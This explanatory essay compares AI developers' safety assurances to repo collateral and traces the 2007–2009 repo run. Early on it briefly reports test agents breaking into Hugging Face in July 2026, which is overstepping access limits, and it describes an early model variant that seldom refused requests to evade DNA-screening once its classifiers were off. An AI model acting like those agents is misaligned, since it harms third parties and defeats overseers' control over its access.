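# What AI safety assurances are worth when trust in developers suddenly collapses

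## What AI safety assurances are and who relies on them

AI developers publish safety claims about their products. A developer may claim, for instance, that its model refuses to help with biological weapons, or that a filter catches the dangerous requests the model would have answered. An assurance is a safety claim together with the evidence the developer offers for it. Regulators, customers, insurers and investors act on assurances, mostly without checking them. The day after a serious incident, they have to decide which of the developer's safety claims they should still act on, and how much to rely on them.

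How far trust falls matters as much as which trust is lost. A company that no longer trusts a developer's agents (AI models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) might take away the model's passwords but still let it draft letters. This became a practical question in July 2026, when OpenAI agents that were being tested broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### The kinds of assurance in use in 2026

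The most general kind of assurance is the published safety framework, in which a developer sets out in advance what it will do once its models cross specified thresholds of danger. Examples include OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the Responsible Scaling Policy of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra announced that the model was the company's first to reach the Preparedness Framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. This means that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI added that it had strengthened its protections accordingly.

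A safety framework is a company's promise about its own conduct, and the company can rewrite it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) began as version 1.0 in September 2023 and reached version 3.4 in July 2026. Revisions can make the promise stricter, as when Anthropic used version 3.2 to give its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governance body separate from management, the power to request outside review of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

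Those risk reports are a second kind of assurance. A system card describes the capabilities, test behaviour and safeguards of one model or a pair of models at release. A risk report covers all of a company's models over several months and argues for a conclusion about how dangerous they are. Anthropic issued its first under the current policy in February 2026, with one appendix redacted. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, then examined the section arguing that there was very low catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. After seeing some non-public material, METR wrote in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." A badly supported conclusion can still be true, but someone who had relied on the rating alone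 would not have known that the argument for it was weak. METR (2026) published an original and an updated review, and expected Anthropic to revise the public text along the lines the update anticipated.

The second report, released in August, ran to 186 pages. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary for security readers, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also retroactively worsened its rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons after discovering an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automatic filters that screen for dangerous content. Anthropic hadn't noticed the gap when it relied on those filters, which shows that an assurance can fail even when nobody is dishonest.

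Much of a system card consists of internal test results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on whether the model obeys restrictions, whether it deceives users when its search tool is broken, and whether it starts unintended communication with other agents. The developer chooses, runs and grades tests like these, and can change them later. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. In a change log entry dated 22 September, it said it had updated some of the alignment tests and added Astra's results on the new versions (OpenAI, 2026), so customers who read the card on release day had not seen those results.

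Outside evaluations come from third-party assessors, who are neither the developer nor anyone relying on the claim. Some test the model itself. The Astra card, for example, includes alignment tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, and by Apollo Research. Others, like METR in the spring, review the developer's argument. In both cases, the developer controls their access. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, report that most outside assessment relies on public information and public products. Developers that allow deeper access typically do so under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a scale of four AI Assurance Levels and places the best current practice at the lowest.

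Developers also make promises in contracts, such as to keep a customer's data separate or to report a security breach within a set number of hours. A relying party (anyone who acts on an assurance) that has a contract with the developer is a counterparty and, unlike the public, has a right to sue if the developer breaks its promise. A contractual promise may be no better supported by evidence than a sentence in a system card, but breaking it costs the developer more, up to whatever limit on liability the contract sets.

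### What an outsider can check in one system card

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published on 17 November 2026, covers two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Its topics include training data, internal use, dangerous capabilities and safeguards. How much of it could a sceptical reader verify?

The easiest part to check is the behaviour of the released product, because anyone with an account can send a request and see whether the model refuses. This check is narrow, since it covers only the requests the tester thought of, on the day the tester sent them.

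The risk ratings are harder to check. OpenAI rated both models Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). It rated Astra High for AI self-improvement and Sol below that level. Outsiders can read the definitions of these levels but cannot repeat the judgement, which rests partly on tests that only OpenAI can run. Some ratings require more trust than others. It is inconvenient for a developer to call its own model dangerous, although doing so also advertises the model's capability. Sol's rating below High is more of a concern because it is reassuring.

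Some of the tests are designed in a way that prevents outsiders from checking them. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of Bio-Probe, which measures whether a model can predict which biological hypotheses an experiment will support. OpenAI built it from 21 experimental results that seven academics had not yet made public. The test works because the results are secret, so the model cannot have read the answers, but the secrecy also means that no reader can rerun it. Publishing the results will only partly solve this problem, because models trained afterwards may have seen them.

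Ordinary outsiders also cannot see some things about a product even when they examine it directly. SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risk, tested GPT-6.2 Astra before release. One of its tests asks an agent to help evade the screening that DNA manufacturers use to stop people buying dangerous sequences. OpenAI trains the model to refuse such requests and uses separate classifiers to block them. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) states that, with the classifiers switched off, an early variant refused 2.1% of requests, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused 100%. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every time.

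With the classifiers on, every version refused every request, both before and after the fix, so a customer testing the finished product would not have discovered the missing layer. That layer matters because, as SecureBio notes, attackers might trick their way past classifiers, and a developer can switch them off for trusted customers. Finding the fault required special access, which SecureBio received on 26 October. It sent preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before release.

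This is about as good as outside testing currently gets. SecureBio kept control of its methods and published a full technical report. Its results also give some support to OpenAI's High rating for biology, since the initial variant scored about 61% on a test of practical virology knowledge where the expert baseline is 21.6%. But readers still have to trust OpenAI that customers now use the configuration SecureBio tested.

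Claims about what happens inside the company are harder for outsiders to check. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published the day after the card, says the company contains models in sandboxes (sealed-off computer environments) during research and closely monitors the ones its own staff use. Outsiders can't verify either practice by testing the public product.

Omissions may be the worst case, since they leave nothing on the page to check. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August document, Mowshowitz says his opinion of Anthropic improved moderately, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". Every document of this kind relies on that presumption. Brundage and colleagues likewise argue that public information rarely shows whether a developer softened or withheld a bad result.

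### Who relies on the claims, and for what decision

Regulators use assurances to decide whether a model may be released or stay on the market. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) argued in *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024) that developers should bear the burden of proving that their systems perform as claimed, and should keep proving it for as long as the systems are in use. It considered certification by an independent body and mandatory pre-release licensing, but noted that licensing could entrench the big companies. Without either, regulators have to rely mostly on what developers choose to share.

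A business customer must decide whether to let an agent into its email, code or payment system, and it may be relying on claims it has never read. Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names, and it explains in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that it can offer Fable to everyone because of that version's cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Fable's general release therefore depends on a claim about safeguards, even if a customer has never considered those risks. Customers also face legal uncertainty. Brundage and colleagues observe that the standard of care for using these systems is unsettled, so a court may later find that a reasonable-looking decision was negligent. A credible outside audit would give the customer evidence to present in court.

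Insurers decide whether to offer a policy, what to charge and what to exclude. They normally price a risk from past losses, but there is little loss data for AI. Brundage and colleagues report that some insurers exclude AI-related harms altogether because the risks are new, poorly understood and potentially catastrophic.

Investors read the same documents for a different purpose, to decide whether to buy shares. When the August risk report appeared, Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported to a financial audience that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code merged into Anthropic's production codebases, and that AI had made the company's research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. These claims are a warning in a risk report, but a shareholder could just as well read them as good news about productivity. Neither shareholders nor readers concerned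 with safety can check the claims from outside the company.

In a crisis, some of these parties can act much faster than others. A customer can cancel an AI agent's passwords in minutes, and a holder of listed shares can sell in seconds. An insurer usually has to honor a policy until renewal. A regulator has to find a legal power and follow a procedure before it can act.

### A loan against collateral

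Lenders have long acted on things they have not checked, and the terms used for one kind of loan, the repo, are useful here. A repo, short for repurchase agreement, is a short-term loan in which the borrower sells a security, such as a bond, and agrees to buy it back for slightly more, often the next day. The security serves as collateral, which the lender keeps if the borrower doesn't buy it back.

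Suppose the bond has a market value of 100 and the lender hands over 95. The gap, as a percentage of the bond's value, is the haircut:

(100 − 95) / 100 = 5%

If the borrower goes bankrupt overnight, the lender sells the bond and gets its money back as long as the bond fetches at least 95 plus the interest due. The haircut is the lender's allowance for being wrong about the collateral, and a lender that starts to have doubts can raise it. At a haircut of 20%, the borrower can borrow only 80 against the same bond. If it was counting on another 95 to repay yesterday's loan, it must find the other 15 elsewhere the same day.

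The lender can also refuse to lend at all. A run is a rapid withdrawal by many lenders, each acting partly because it expects the others to withdraw. That expectation alone can be enough to make a lender withdraw. A borrower who could easily repay any one lender may be unable to repay all of them at once, so even a lender with no complaint about the bond has a reason to withdraw before the others.

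AI assurances resemble repo collateral in that people often rely on them without checking them. A repo lender does not normally investigate a good bond before taking it for one night, because the bond is information-insensitive, meaning that it is not worth the cost of checking. System cards get some of the same treatment. Even Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a long review of the November card, tries to skip the parts that "look exactly the way you would expect". In this comparison, the assurance is the bond, what the relying party risks on it is the loan, and whatever the relying party holds back is the haircut. A company that lets an agent act freely on its live systems is applying a small haircut. If it confines the agent to a test copy after an incident, it has raised the haircut, and an insurer that excludes AI harms altogether has set it at 100%. The history of repo is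 useful because it is a well-documented case of many parties raising their haircuts together, on good collateral as well as bad.

The comparison with repo lending is only an analogy. A lender left holding a bond can sell it at a market price, but a system card has no market price, and a company whose agent has wiped a database holds nothing it can sell. The AI case also looks worse because most safety claims come from the developer itself, so a relying party that stops trusting the developer has to reconsider how much those claims are worth. The bond in a repo is usually the debt of someone other than the borrower, such as a government or a pool of homeowners, so a lender can stop trusting the borrower and still trust the bond.

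## Why people stop checking safe assets, and why they start again

A lender who takes a bond overnight without investigating it has usually made a sensible choice, because the investigation would cost more than it could save. Trouble comes when investigating becomes worth the cost for many lenders at once. *The Information View of Financial Crises* (Dang, Gorton and Holmstrom, 2019) uses this comparison in a theory of why people can accept an asset for years without asking about it, and why modest bad news can then cut what they will risk on it by much more than its value has fallen.

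### Money that people had to inspect

Before the American Civil War, hundreds of banks printed their own paper money. A Bank of Virginia note bought less than its face value in Philadelphia, and the discount kept changing. Dang and colleagues quote an 1896 account of how a merchant checked such a note when a customer offered it. The merchant looked it up in a newspaper called a detector, studied it for two or three minutes and held it up to the light. Banks filed their notes on pins, so a note full of pinholes had been through a bank many times and was probably genuine. People who didn't know the trade had little choice but to take the note, and they lost money to people who did.

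*Financial Intermediaries and Liquidity Creation* (Gorton and Pennacchi, 1990) explained how a security can spare people this work. The issuer splits the income from an underlying asset, for instance into a fixed sum that is paid first and a remainder that takes the gains and losses. News about the asset then mostly affects the remainder, so someone who holds only the fixed part, such as a bank depositor, has little to lose to a better-informed trader. According to Gorton and Pennacchi's working paper *Transaction Contracts*, the people who need this protection are those who know relatively little and unexpectedly have to trade.

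The debt in the 1990 theory carries no risk, so the theory can never produce a crisis, as Dang, Gorton and Holmstrom (2020) point out in *Ignorance, Debt and Financial Crises*. In their model, debt occasionally defaults, so people accept it without question most of the time but can change their minds.

Holmstrom (2015), in *Understanding the Role of Debt in the Financial System*, illustrates the idea with a pawnshop. Someone who needs cash could sell a watch, but then buyer and seller would have to agree on its value. If the owner pawns it instead, they don't have to agree, because the broker can lend little enough to be sure of getting the money back and the owner can redeem the watch later. A repo works the same way, and Holmstrom argues that when such a market is working well, people trade with "no questions asked."

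### When checking becomes worth its cost

Checking collateral is useful only if it changes the lender's decision. That happens when the check reveals that the collateral is worth less than the loan, so the lender refuses and avoids the shortfall. To find the value of checking, multiply the shortfall in each bad outcome by the probability of that outcome, and add up the results. Nobody checks as long as

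expected loss that checking would avoid < cost of checking

Dang and colleagues call a security information-insensitive if nobody finds it worth investigating and everyone knows this. The second condition matters because a lender who would never investigate can still lose money to someone who has investigated.

In a simplified example, a bond will pay 100, or 40 with probability q, and finding out which costs 2. At q = 1%, the bond is worth 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 40 = 99.4. A lender who lends the full 99.4 has a 1% chance of losing 59.4, so checking would save 0.59 on average. Nobody checks, because that is less than the 2 it costs.

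Then bad news raises q to 10%, and the bond's value drops to 94. Checking before lending 94 would save 0.1 × 54 = 5.4, well above the cost. A borrower who wants a loan that nobody has a reason to investigate must now ask for less. The largest such loan, L, satisfies

0.1 × (L − 40) = 2

so L = 60. The bond has lost about 5% of its value, but the haircut has gone from zero to 36%.

| Chance of the bad outcome | Value of the bond | Average saving from checking a full-value loan | Largest loan nobody checks | Haircut |
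|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.4 | 0.59 | 99.4 | 0% |
| 3% | 98.2 | 1.75 | 98.2 | 0% |
| 5% | 97.0 | 2.85 | 80.0 | 18% |
| 10% | 94.0 | 5.40 | 60.0 | 36% |

The risk can rise from 1% to 3% without changing the haircut. At about 3.5%, checking becomes worthwhile, and the haircut rises quickly from there. Someone who judged the bond's safety by how readily lenders accepted it would therefore miss the earlier increase in risk.

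Charging more interest doesn't remove a lender's incentive to check. A lender who hands over 94 and asks for 100 back breaks even on average, since 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 40 = 94. But a lender who spends 2 on a check can turn down the bad bonds and come out 3.4 ahead on average. The lenders who didn't check then get more than their share of the bad ones. Economists call this adverse selection, and the fear of it can stop people trading even when nobody has investigated. A smaller loan removes the incentive to check. Lenders can also ask for more or safer collateral, or lend for a shorter time.

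Oddly, cheaper checking lowers the amount people will lend without checking. If an investigation cost 0.5 instead of 2, the largest unchecked loan at q = 10% would be 45. Dang and colleagues accept this and say that an infinite cost of checking would be best for this kind of debt.

The drop can be much bigger than in the bond example. In an example from the 2020 paper by Dang and colleagues, a bank needs to raise 0.3 and holds collateral worth 1. Very bad news cuts the collateral to 0.4, which still covers the 0.3, so the bank is solvent. But because checking the collateral costs only 0.001, the bank can raise only 0.04 of the 0.3 it needs without giving anyone a reason to investigate.

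A bank that badly needs the full 0.3 can still ask for it and let the buyer investigate, but there is a more than one-in-three chance that the buyer will walk away. Because a bank may switch between these two responses, a small fall in collateral value sometimes reduces trade more than a large one. This makes it hard for a regulator to predict the size of a crisis, even if it can see the collateral's price.

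### What lenders did in practice

Some of the best evidence comes from US money market funds, which invest in short-term debt and are treated by savers much like bank accounts. In 2011, savers learned that some funds had lent to European banks exposed to a possible government default. Dang and colleagues review work by Gallagher and others, who counted visits to the funds' filings on the US securities regulator's website. Investors rarely looked at the filings before June 2011 but often did afterwards, almost entirely for funds with a high share of institutional investors. Those funds also had the largest withdrawals. The investors who could check most easily started first, as the theory predicts.

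Another study in the review, by Pérignon and others, covers the European market for certificates of deposit, a form of short-term bank debt, from 2008 to 2014. Lenders mostly adjusted how much they lent rather than how much they charged riskier banks, which fits the theory. But the market as a whole never froze. Lenders cut off particular banks, and those banks tended to perform worse later. So people who start checking don't necessarily panic, and they can direct their distrust at the right targets.

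The evidence for a sharp threshold comes from Gorton's 1988 study of the United States between 1863 and 1914, which found that banking panics occurred whenever unexpected news of a coming recession exceeded a certain size, and only then. But there were only five major panics, and Gorton helped create the theory.

Holmstrom points to trades in securities backed by home equity loans during the crisis of 2007. Until that June, traders seem to have agreed on what these securities were worth. Then two investment funds run by the bank Bear Stearns collapsed, and prices diverged, as one would expect if traders had begun to rely on their own judgement. Holmstrom concedes that once a run is under way, this effect is hard to separate from others, such as forced sales.

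### How a small shock becomes a large collapse

The losses that set off that crisis were small. Gorton and Ordonez (2012), in *Collateral Crises*, cite a calculation that by February 2011 investors had lost 0.17% of the principal on $1.9 trillion of top-rated subprime mortgage bonds dating from 2004 to 2007. Yet Ben Bernanke, who chaired the US central bank during the crisis, testified that 12 of the country's 13 most important financial institutions had been at risk of failing within a week or two.

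Gorton and Ordonez explain the mismatch with a model in which firms borrow against land. Good land has oil under it and bad land is worthless, but a lender has to pay for drilling to find out which is which. Lenders don't drill as long as

chance the land is bad × chance the borrower can't repay × size of loan < cost of drilling

The borrower's prospects matter because the lender gets the land only if the borrower fails. Lenders may therefore start investigating ordinary collateral because business is bad.

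At the start of the model, everyone knows the quality of every plot of land. In the paper's numerical illustration, a tenth of the plots are redrawn at random each period, with a 92% chance of coming out good. If nobody drills to check them, about 59% of plots still have a known quality after five periods, but only about 0.5% after fifty. Lenders treat the rest as average. Because average quality is high, firms with bad land can now borrow too, and output rises.

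Then some of the good land goes bad, and nobody knows which plots. An earlier draft, Gorton and Ordonez (2011), compares shocks of different sizes. When 3% of the good land spoiled, the economy was unaffected. At 9%, firms had to borrow less to keep lenders from checking, and at 10% lenders began to check. The same shock also did far more damage in period 50 than in period 5, because by then it cast doubt on nearly every plot. The long period without checking had made the economy more fragile, even though the average quality of the land had not changed.

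Private lenders in this model check less than would be best for everyone. A lender pays for drilling to decide on one loan, but the result stays useful to later lenders until the land changes. A planner who counted those later benefits would treat drilling as cheaper. If the planner values next period's output at 95% of this period's, and nine plots in ten keep their quality, the effective cost of a check is 1 − 0.95 × 0.9, or about 15% of the cost to a private lender. Gorton and Ordonez add that even this planner would sometimes accept the risk of a crisis, because the boom also has value.

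### One false claim and the claims that remain

None of these economists was writing about AI. The following illustration, with invented numbers, applies their reasoning to safety claims.

Suppose there are two kinds of AI developer, and a relying party can't tell them apart. Nine in ten are reliable, and each of their safety claims is true with probability 0.99. One in ten is careless, and each of its claims is true with probability 0.70. Before any incident, the relying party should believe a given claim with probability

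0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.961

or about 96%. Now one claim proves false. A reliable developer rarely makes false claims, so the failure is strong evidence of carelessness. The chance that this developer is careless rises from 10% to

(0.1 × 0.30) / (0.1 × 0.30 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 77%

and belief in each of its other claims falls to

0.23 × 0.99 + 0.77 × 0.70 ≈ 0.77

(Both come to 77% by coincidence.) The filters and test results behind the other claims are the same as the day before. The loss of trust in those claims is contagion, the spread of distrust from a party that failed to others that nobody has shown to have failed. Here it spreads between claims because they share an author.

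Suppose that checking a claim costs $1 million, and that a false claim costs the relying party everything it has at risk. Checking pays once the amount at risk, multiplied by the chance that the claim is false, exceeds $1 million. Before the incident that chance is 3.9%, so the relying party will risk up to about $26 million without checking. Afterwards the chance is 23.3%, and the limit is $4.3 million. A one-fifth drop in the relying party's belief that the claim is true therefore cuts the amount it will risk without checking by five sixths.

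An incident would therefore affect customers differently depending on how much they have at stake. A firm with $3 million at stake would have no more reason to investigate than before, but one with $20 million at stake would have to pay for a check or reduce its exposure. It could give the developer's agents fewer permissions, review their work every hour instead of every week, or demand a larger payout if something goes wrong. Similarly, the lender can make a smaller loan, shorten its term or ask for more collateral.

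The results depend heavily on how often careless developers make false claims. If their claims were true 95% of the time instead of 70%, the limit would fall only from about $71 million to $41 million. With the original numbers, a second false claim would lower the limit only to $3.4 million, because the first would already have caused most of the fall. If everyone already knew which developers were reliable, there would be no contagion of this kind. The model also treats each claim as a separate draw, but two claims that depend on the same filter can fail together, while one team's failure may be weak evidence about another team's work. Outside tests can also raise belief again.

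Like private lenders, customers can check too little, because the benefit of a check is spread over many of them. Suppose a hundred customers each have $4 million at risk. Before the incident, a $1 million check would save each of them $156,000 on average, so none of them will pay for it, even though together they would save $15.6 million.

### Whether ignorance is useful

If investigating collateral makes loans smaller, lenders and borrowers may be better off when nobody can investigate. Holmstrom defends a version of this argument for money markets, the markets for short-term debt. He gives the example of De Beers, which sells wholesale diamonds in envelopes. Buyers may check that the stones match the general description, but they may not search through the envelopes for the best ones, and a buyer who refuses an envelope gets no more envelopes. At wholesale used-car auctions, dealers can't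 open the doors or the hood until the car comes up for sale, and the sale takes about a minute and a half. More inspection would take time and mostly decide who got the better goods, without improving the goods themselves.

Gorton and Ordonez reach a similar conclusion with a model in which firms use land as collateral. Bad land is poor collateral, but a firm's project succeeds 60% of the time whatever is under its land. If lenders never find out which land is bad, every firm can borrow and output reaches its maximum, a state Gorton and Ordonez call "blissful ignorance".

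This argument works only because the hidden fact does no harm while it stays hidden. Suppose every firm operating on bad land contaminates its neighbours' water. In the numerical illustration, leaving plots unchecked is worth about 0.8 per firm, because it saves 0.35 per firm on drilling and lets the 8% of firms with bad land produce an average surplus of 5.6 each. If each of those firms also does damage D, the damage averages 0.08 × D across all firms. Once D is above about 10, checking every plot is better than checking none.

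Safety claims are like the contaminated land. If a filter for dangerous biology requests doesn't work, the requests get through whether or not customers trust it. During the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers, neither the company nor its customers knew about the problem, which is the "symmetric ignorance" that Holmstrom finds useful in money markets. Nobody lost confidence, but that confidence would have been worth protecting only if the filters had worked.

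Often developers and outsiders aren't equally ignorant. A developer has run its own tests and knows which results it left out. Keeping outsiders uninformed then favours the developer, which is the problem Gorton and Pennacchi wanted safe debt to solve.

A sudden loss of confidence harms customers when they abandon a sound product because they can't tell it from a bad one. There are also good reasons to keep some evidence from the public, such as details that would help an attacker or the answers to a test. These are reasons to limit who sees the evidence, but they don't justify having no independent review.

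Holmstrom warns that whatever makes these markets run smoothly in good times "pushes risk into the tail", and doesn't claim that opacity is always good for society. Judge (2019), in *The New Mechanisms of Market Inefficiency*, goes further, arguing that defenders of opacity have explained how to create assets that nobody questions, but not how those assets survive once people do have questions. Before 2007, each mortgage security had its own loans and its own rules for sharing out the payments. People could have found out much of this, but nobody had. When rating agency downgrades suddenly made the details matter, nobody could readily supply them.

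The same could happen with safety claims, because customers may be unable to buy the $1 million check in the week after an incident. SecureBio needed special access and two and a half weeks to test GPT-6.2 Astra, even with the developer cooperating. Without a check, a customer can only decide whether the product is worth the risk. If an agent brings in $1 million and puts $10 million at risk, the expected loss in the illustration is $390,000 before the incident and $2.3 million after it. The customer would then stop using the agent, even if the remaining claims were all true.

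## The run on repo in 2007–2009

Economists developed much of this theory to explain what happened to repo lending during the financial crisis of 2007–2009. For years, lenders had accepted bonds backed by home loans, car loans and credit card debts as collateral without studying them. When some of the home loans went bad, lenders reduced how much they would lend against nearly all such bonds, including those with no home loans behind them. Economists agree that this happened in part of the repo market but still disagree about how much of the crisis it explains.

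### Bonds made from pools of loans

A securitised bond is a claim on a pool of loans. For instance, a bank sells thousands of mortgages to a shell company, which pays for them by issuing bonds in layers. Losses fall first on the bottom layer and reach the top layer, usually rated AAA, only after wiping out everything beneath it. Banks also securitised car loans, student loans and credit card debts. They pooled the weaker layers of many mortgage deals into new bonds called collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), most of which received AAA or AA ratings. Gorton and Metrick (2012), in *Securitized banking and the run on repo*, note how hard it was to find out what lay behind any one layer of a CDO.

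These bonds made popular collateral because many large investors needed somewhere to keep cash. A pension fund or company treasurer with $100 million can't get deposit insurance for it. An overnight repo is a fair substitute because the lender can get its cash back the next day by declining to renew, and US law exempts repo from the freeze that bankruptcy imposes on most other creditors. The biggest US investment banks borrowed through repo to fund roughly half of their assets.

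With so much protection, lenders had little reason to study the bonds. *Haircuts* (Gorton and Metrick, 2009) describes repo as a market of trillions of dollars with "little or no due diligence". In the trades Gorton and Metrick examined from early 2007, banks lent each other the full market value of even the riskiest mortgage bonds (a haircut of zero).

### How the doubts spread beyond housing

Between 2001 and 2006, US lenders made about $2.5 trillion of subprime mortgages, which are home loans to people with poor credit records, no proof of income or no down payment. Many of these loans had a fixed interest rate for two or three years and then a much higher one, so borrowers had to refinance before the increase, which they could do only while house prices kept rising.

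Once the loans began to fail, lenders knew that somebody would lose money but couldn't tell which banks held the bad bonds. In *Haircuts*, Gorton and Metrick compare this to a food scare in which regulators find E. coli in bagged spinach and shoppers stop buying bagged lettuce too.

Gorton and Metrick collected 392 series of credit spreads, mostly on securitised bonds, to trace how the fear travelled. A spread is the extra interest investors demand over a benchmark rate, and it rises as the bond's price falls. They compared these spreads with two measures of trouble. The first, the ABX index, tracks the spread on a basket of 20 subprime mortgage bonds, so it shows how badly investors thought subprime was doing. The second, the LIBOR–OIS spread, shows how far banks trusted each other. LIBOR was the interest rate on unsecured loans between banks, here for three months. OIS, the overnight index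 swap rate, reflects the overnight rates traders expect over the same three months, with almost no money at risk if a bank fails. The gap between the two rates is therefore mostly compensation for counterparty risk, the risk that the other side of a deal won't pay.

The subprime market deteriorated first. Between January and the end of June 2007, the ABX spread rose from 1.53 to 6.69 percentage points, while LIBOR–OIS stayed at about 0.08. The ABX spread reached 17.38 by the end of July. Banks visibly started to distrust each other only after that, when LIBOR–OIS jumped to 0.40 on 9 August and 0.96 on 10 September. Gorton and Metrick say the reason for the August timing is "perhaps unknowable". LIBOR–OIS passed 1 percentage point for the first time on 15 September 2008, when the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, and peaked at 3.64 on 10 October.

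Bonds with no link to housing lost value as well. In the first half of 2007, AAA bonds made from credit card debts paid slightly less than LIBOR. In 2008 they paid 1.85 percentage points more on average, and 5.5 points more at the worst moment. Bonds made from car loans did about as badly.

Gorton and Metrick then tested which of the two measures moved with these spreads from week to week, after allowing for changes in share prices, interest rates and market volatility. Of the 176 US series unrelated to subprime, 117 rose and fell with LIBOR–OIS to a statistically significant degree, while changes in the ABX predicted the spreads no better than noise. If investors had been marking down credit card bonds because of new bad news about subprime mortgages, the spreads should have followed the ABX. The results suggest that the fear reached other bonds through the banks. A lender who thinks a bank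 might fail has to consider how it would sell that bank's collateral quickly, whatever the collateral is.

LIBOR–OIS also rises when banks want to hold on to their cash. To check whether this explained the relationship, Gorton and Metrick used a separate measure, available up to April 2008, of the gap between what riskier and safer banks paid to borrow overnight. The part of LIBOR–OIS that this measure could predict accounted for nearly all of the relationship. Investors may also have foreseen a recession that would hurt both banks and credit card borrowers. This is harder to rule out, so Gorton and Metrick describe a correlation rather than a cause.

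### What happened to haircuts

The table gives the average haircut Gorton and Metrick report for each type of collateral. The data come from one high-quality dealer bank (a bank that trades securities for itself and its clients) and cover its repos with other such banks. The 2008 figures include January 2009.

| Collateral | First half of 2007 | Second half of 2007 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate bonds, rated BBB+ to AAA | 0% | 0% | 0.9% |
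| Car loan, credit card and student loan bonds, A to AAA | 0% | 0.9% | 9.5% |
| Residential and commercial mortgage bonds, AA to AAA | 0% | 1.8% | 17.1% |
| Residential and commercial mortgage bonds, below AA | 0% | 3.7% | 18.6% |
| Bonds made from company loans, AA to AAA | 0% | 1.8% | 18.7% |
| CDOs, AA to AAA | 0% | 8.3% | 53.5% |
| CDOs and company loan bonds without public prices | 0% | 10.5% | 57.3% |
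| Subprime bonds, and other loan-backed bonds without public prices | 0% | 7.7% | 68.0% |

Haircuts rose most on the collateral closest to subprime. By the end, dealers refused some of these bonds, which counts as a haircut of 100%. But haircuts on bonds made from car loans and credit card debts also rose about ten times as much as those on corporate bonds, although many of the car loan and credit card bonds had better ratings. Lenders seem to have distrusted bonds because they were securitised, whether or not they contained mortgages.

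The average haircut across these types of collateral rose from zero in early 2007 to nearly 50% in late 2008. Economists often quote this figure, but the haircut on the average repo loan was never close to 50%. The figure gives every type equal weight, however little people used it, and counts the types that lenders refused at 100%. It also leaves out US government bonds, the most common collateral.

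The statistical evidence on why haircuts rose is thinner than the evidence on spreads. Repo interest rates rose and fell with LIBOR–OIS, but haircuts didn't. For three of the five types of collateral that Gorton and Metrick could test, haircuts moved with the near-future volatility of the collateral's spread. They suspect that a run needs both a doubtful borrower and doubtful collateral. A lender has little to worry about if the borrower is sure to repay or if the collateral can easily be sold at a known price.

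### The haircut spiral

A dealer has to cover the haircut with its own money. If it has equity (money of its own) of 10 and lenders apply a 5% haircut to everything it owns, the most it can own is

10 / 0.05 = 200

of which it has borrowed 190. Copeland, Martin and Walker (2011), in *Repo Runs*, reach the same multiple step by step. A dealer with $1 billion buys securities, borrows $950 million against them, buys more securities with that, borrows $902.5 million against those, and so on until it owns $20 billion.

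Now suppose lenders raise the haircut to 10%. The same equity supports only

10 / 0.10 = 100

so the dealer has to sell half of what it owns. No bond has defaulted and the dealer hasn't lost anything yet. It could avoid the sale by raising another 10 of equity, and some banks did sell new shares early in the crisis, but the amounts fell far short of what they needed.

If many dealers have to sell at the same time, prices fall. *Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity* (2009), by Markus Brunnermeier and Lasse Pedersen, models two loops that can follow. In the first, losses from lower prices reduce a dealer's equity, so it has to sell more, which lowers prices again. The second works through margins, the extra collateral that haircuts require. Falling and erratic prices make lenders raise haircuts, which forces more sales and makes prices more erratic still.

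The loops are much worse together. If prices fall by 1%, the dealer with 200 of assets and 10 of equity loses 2, leaving equity of 8 and assets of 198. At the old haircut of 5%, that equity supports 160 of assets, so the dealer has to sell 38. If lenders also raise the haircut to 10%, it supports only 80, and the dealer has to sell 118. If the selling then lowers the price of the remaining 80 by 2%, the dealer loses another 1.6. Its equity of 6.4 now supports only 64 of assets, so it has to sell again.

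Gorton and Metrick apply the same arithmetic to the whole market. If banks borrow $10 trillion through repo with no haircut and the average haircut then rises to 20%, they have to find $2 trillion elsewhere. Rising haircuts could bankrupt a banking system this way, but whether they did depends on how much banks had borrowed against the bonds that lenders no longer wanted.

### How large was the run?

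Adding up repo loans overstates how much cash lenders put in. If a hedge fund borrows $1 from a dealer, the dealer borrows it from a second dealer, and the second dealer borrows it from a money market fund, all against the same bond, there are $3 of repo loans but only $1 of new money. *Sizing Up Repo* (Krishnamurthy, Nagel and Orlov, 2014) therefore measures lending at the end of the chain, where the cash comes from. It uses data on about 16,000 repos from the filings of the 20 largest money market fund groups, along with survey data on securities lenders, which lend out shares and bonds and reinvest the cash they receive as collateral. Together these lenders supplied more than half of the cash that entered through repo.

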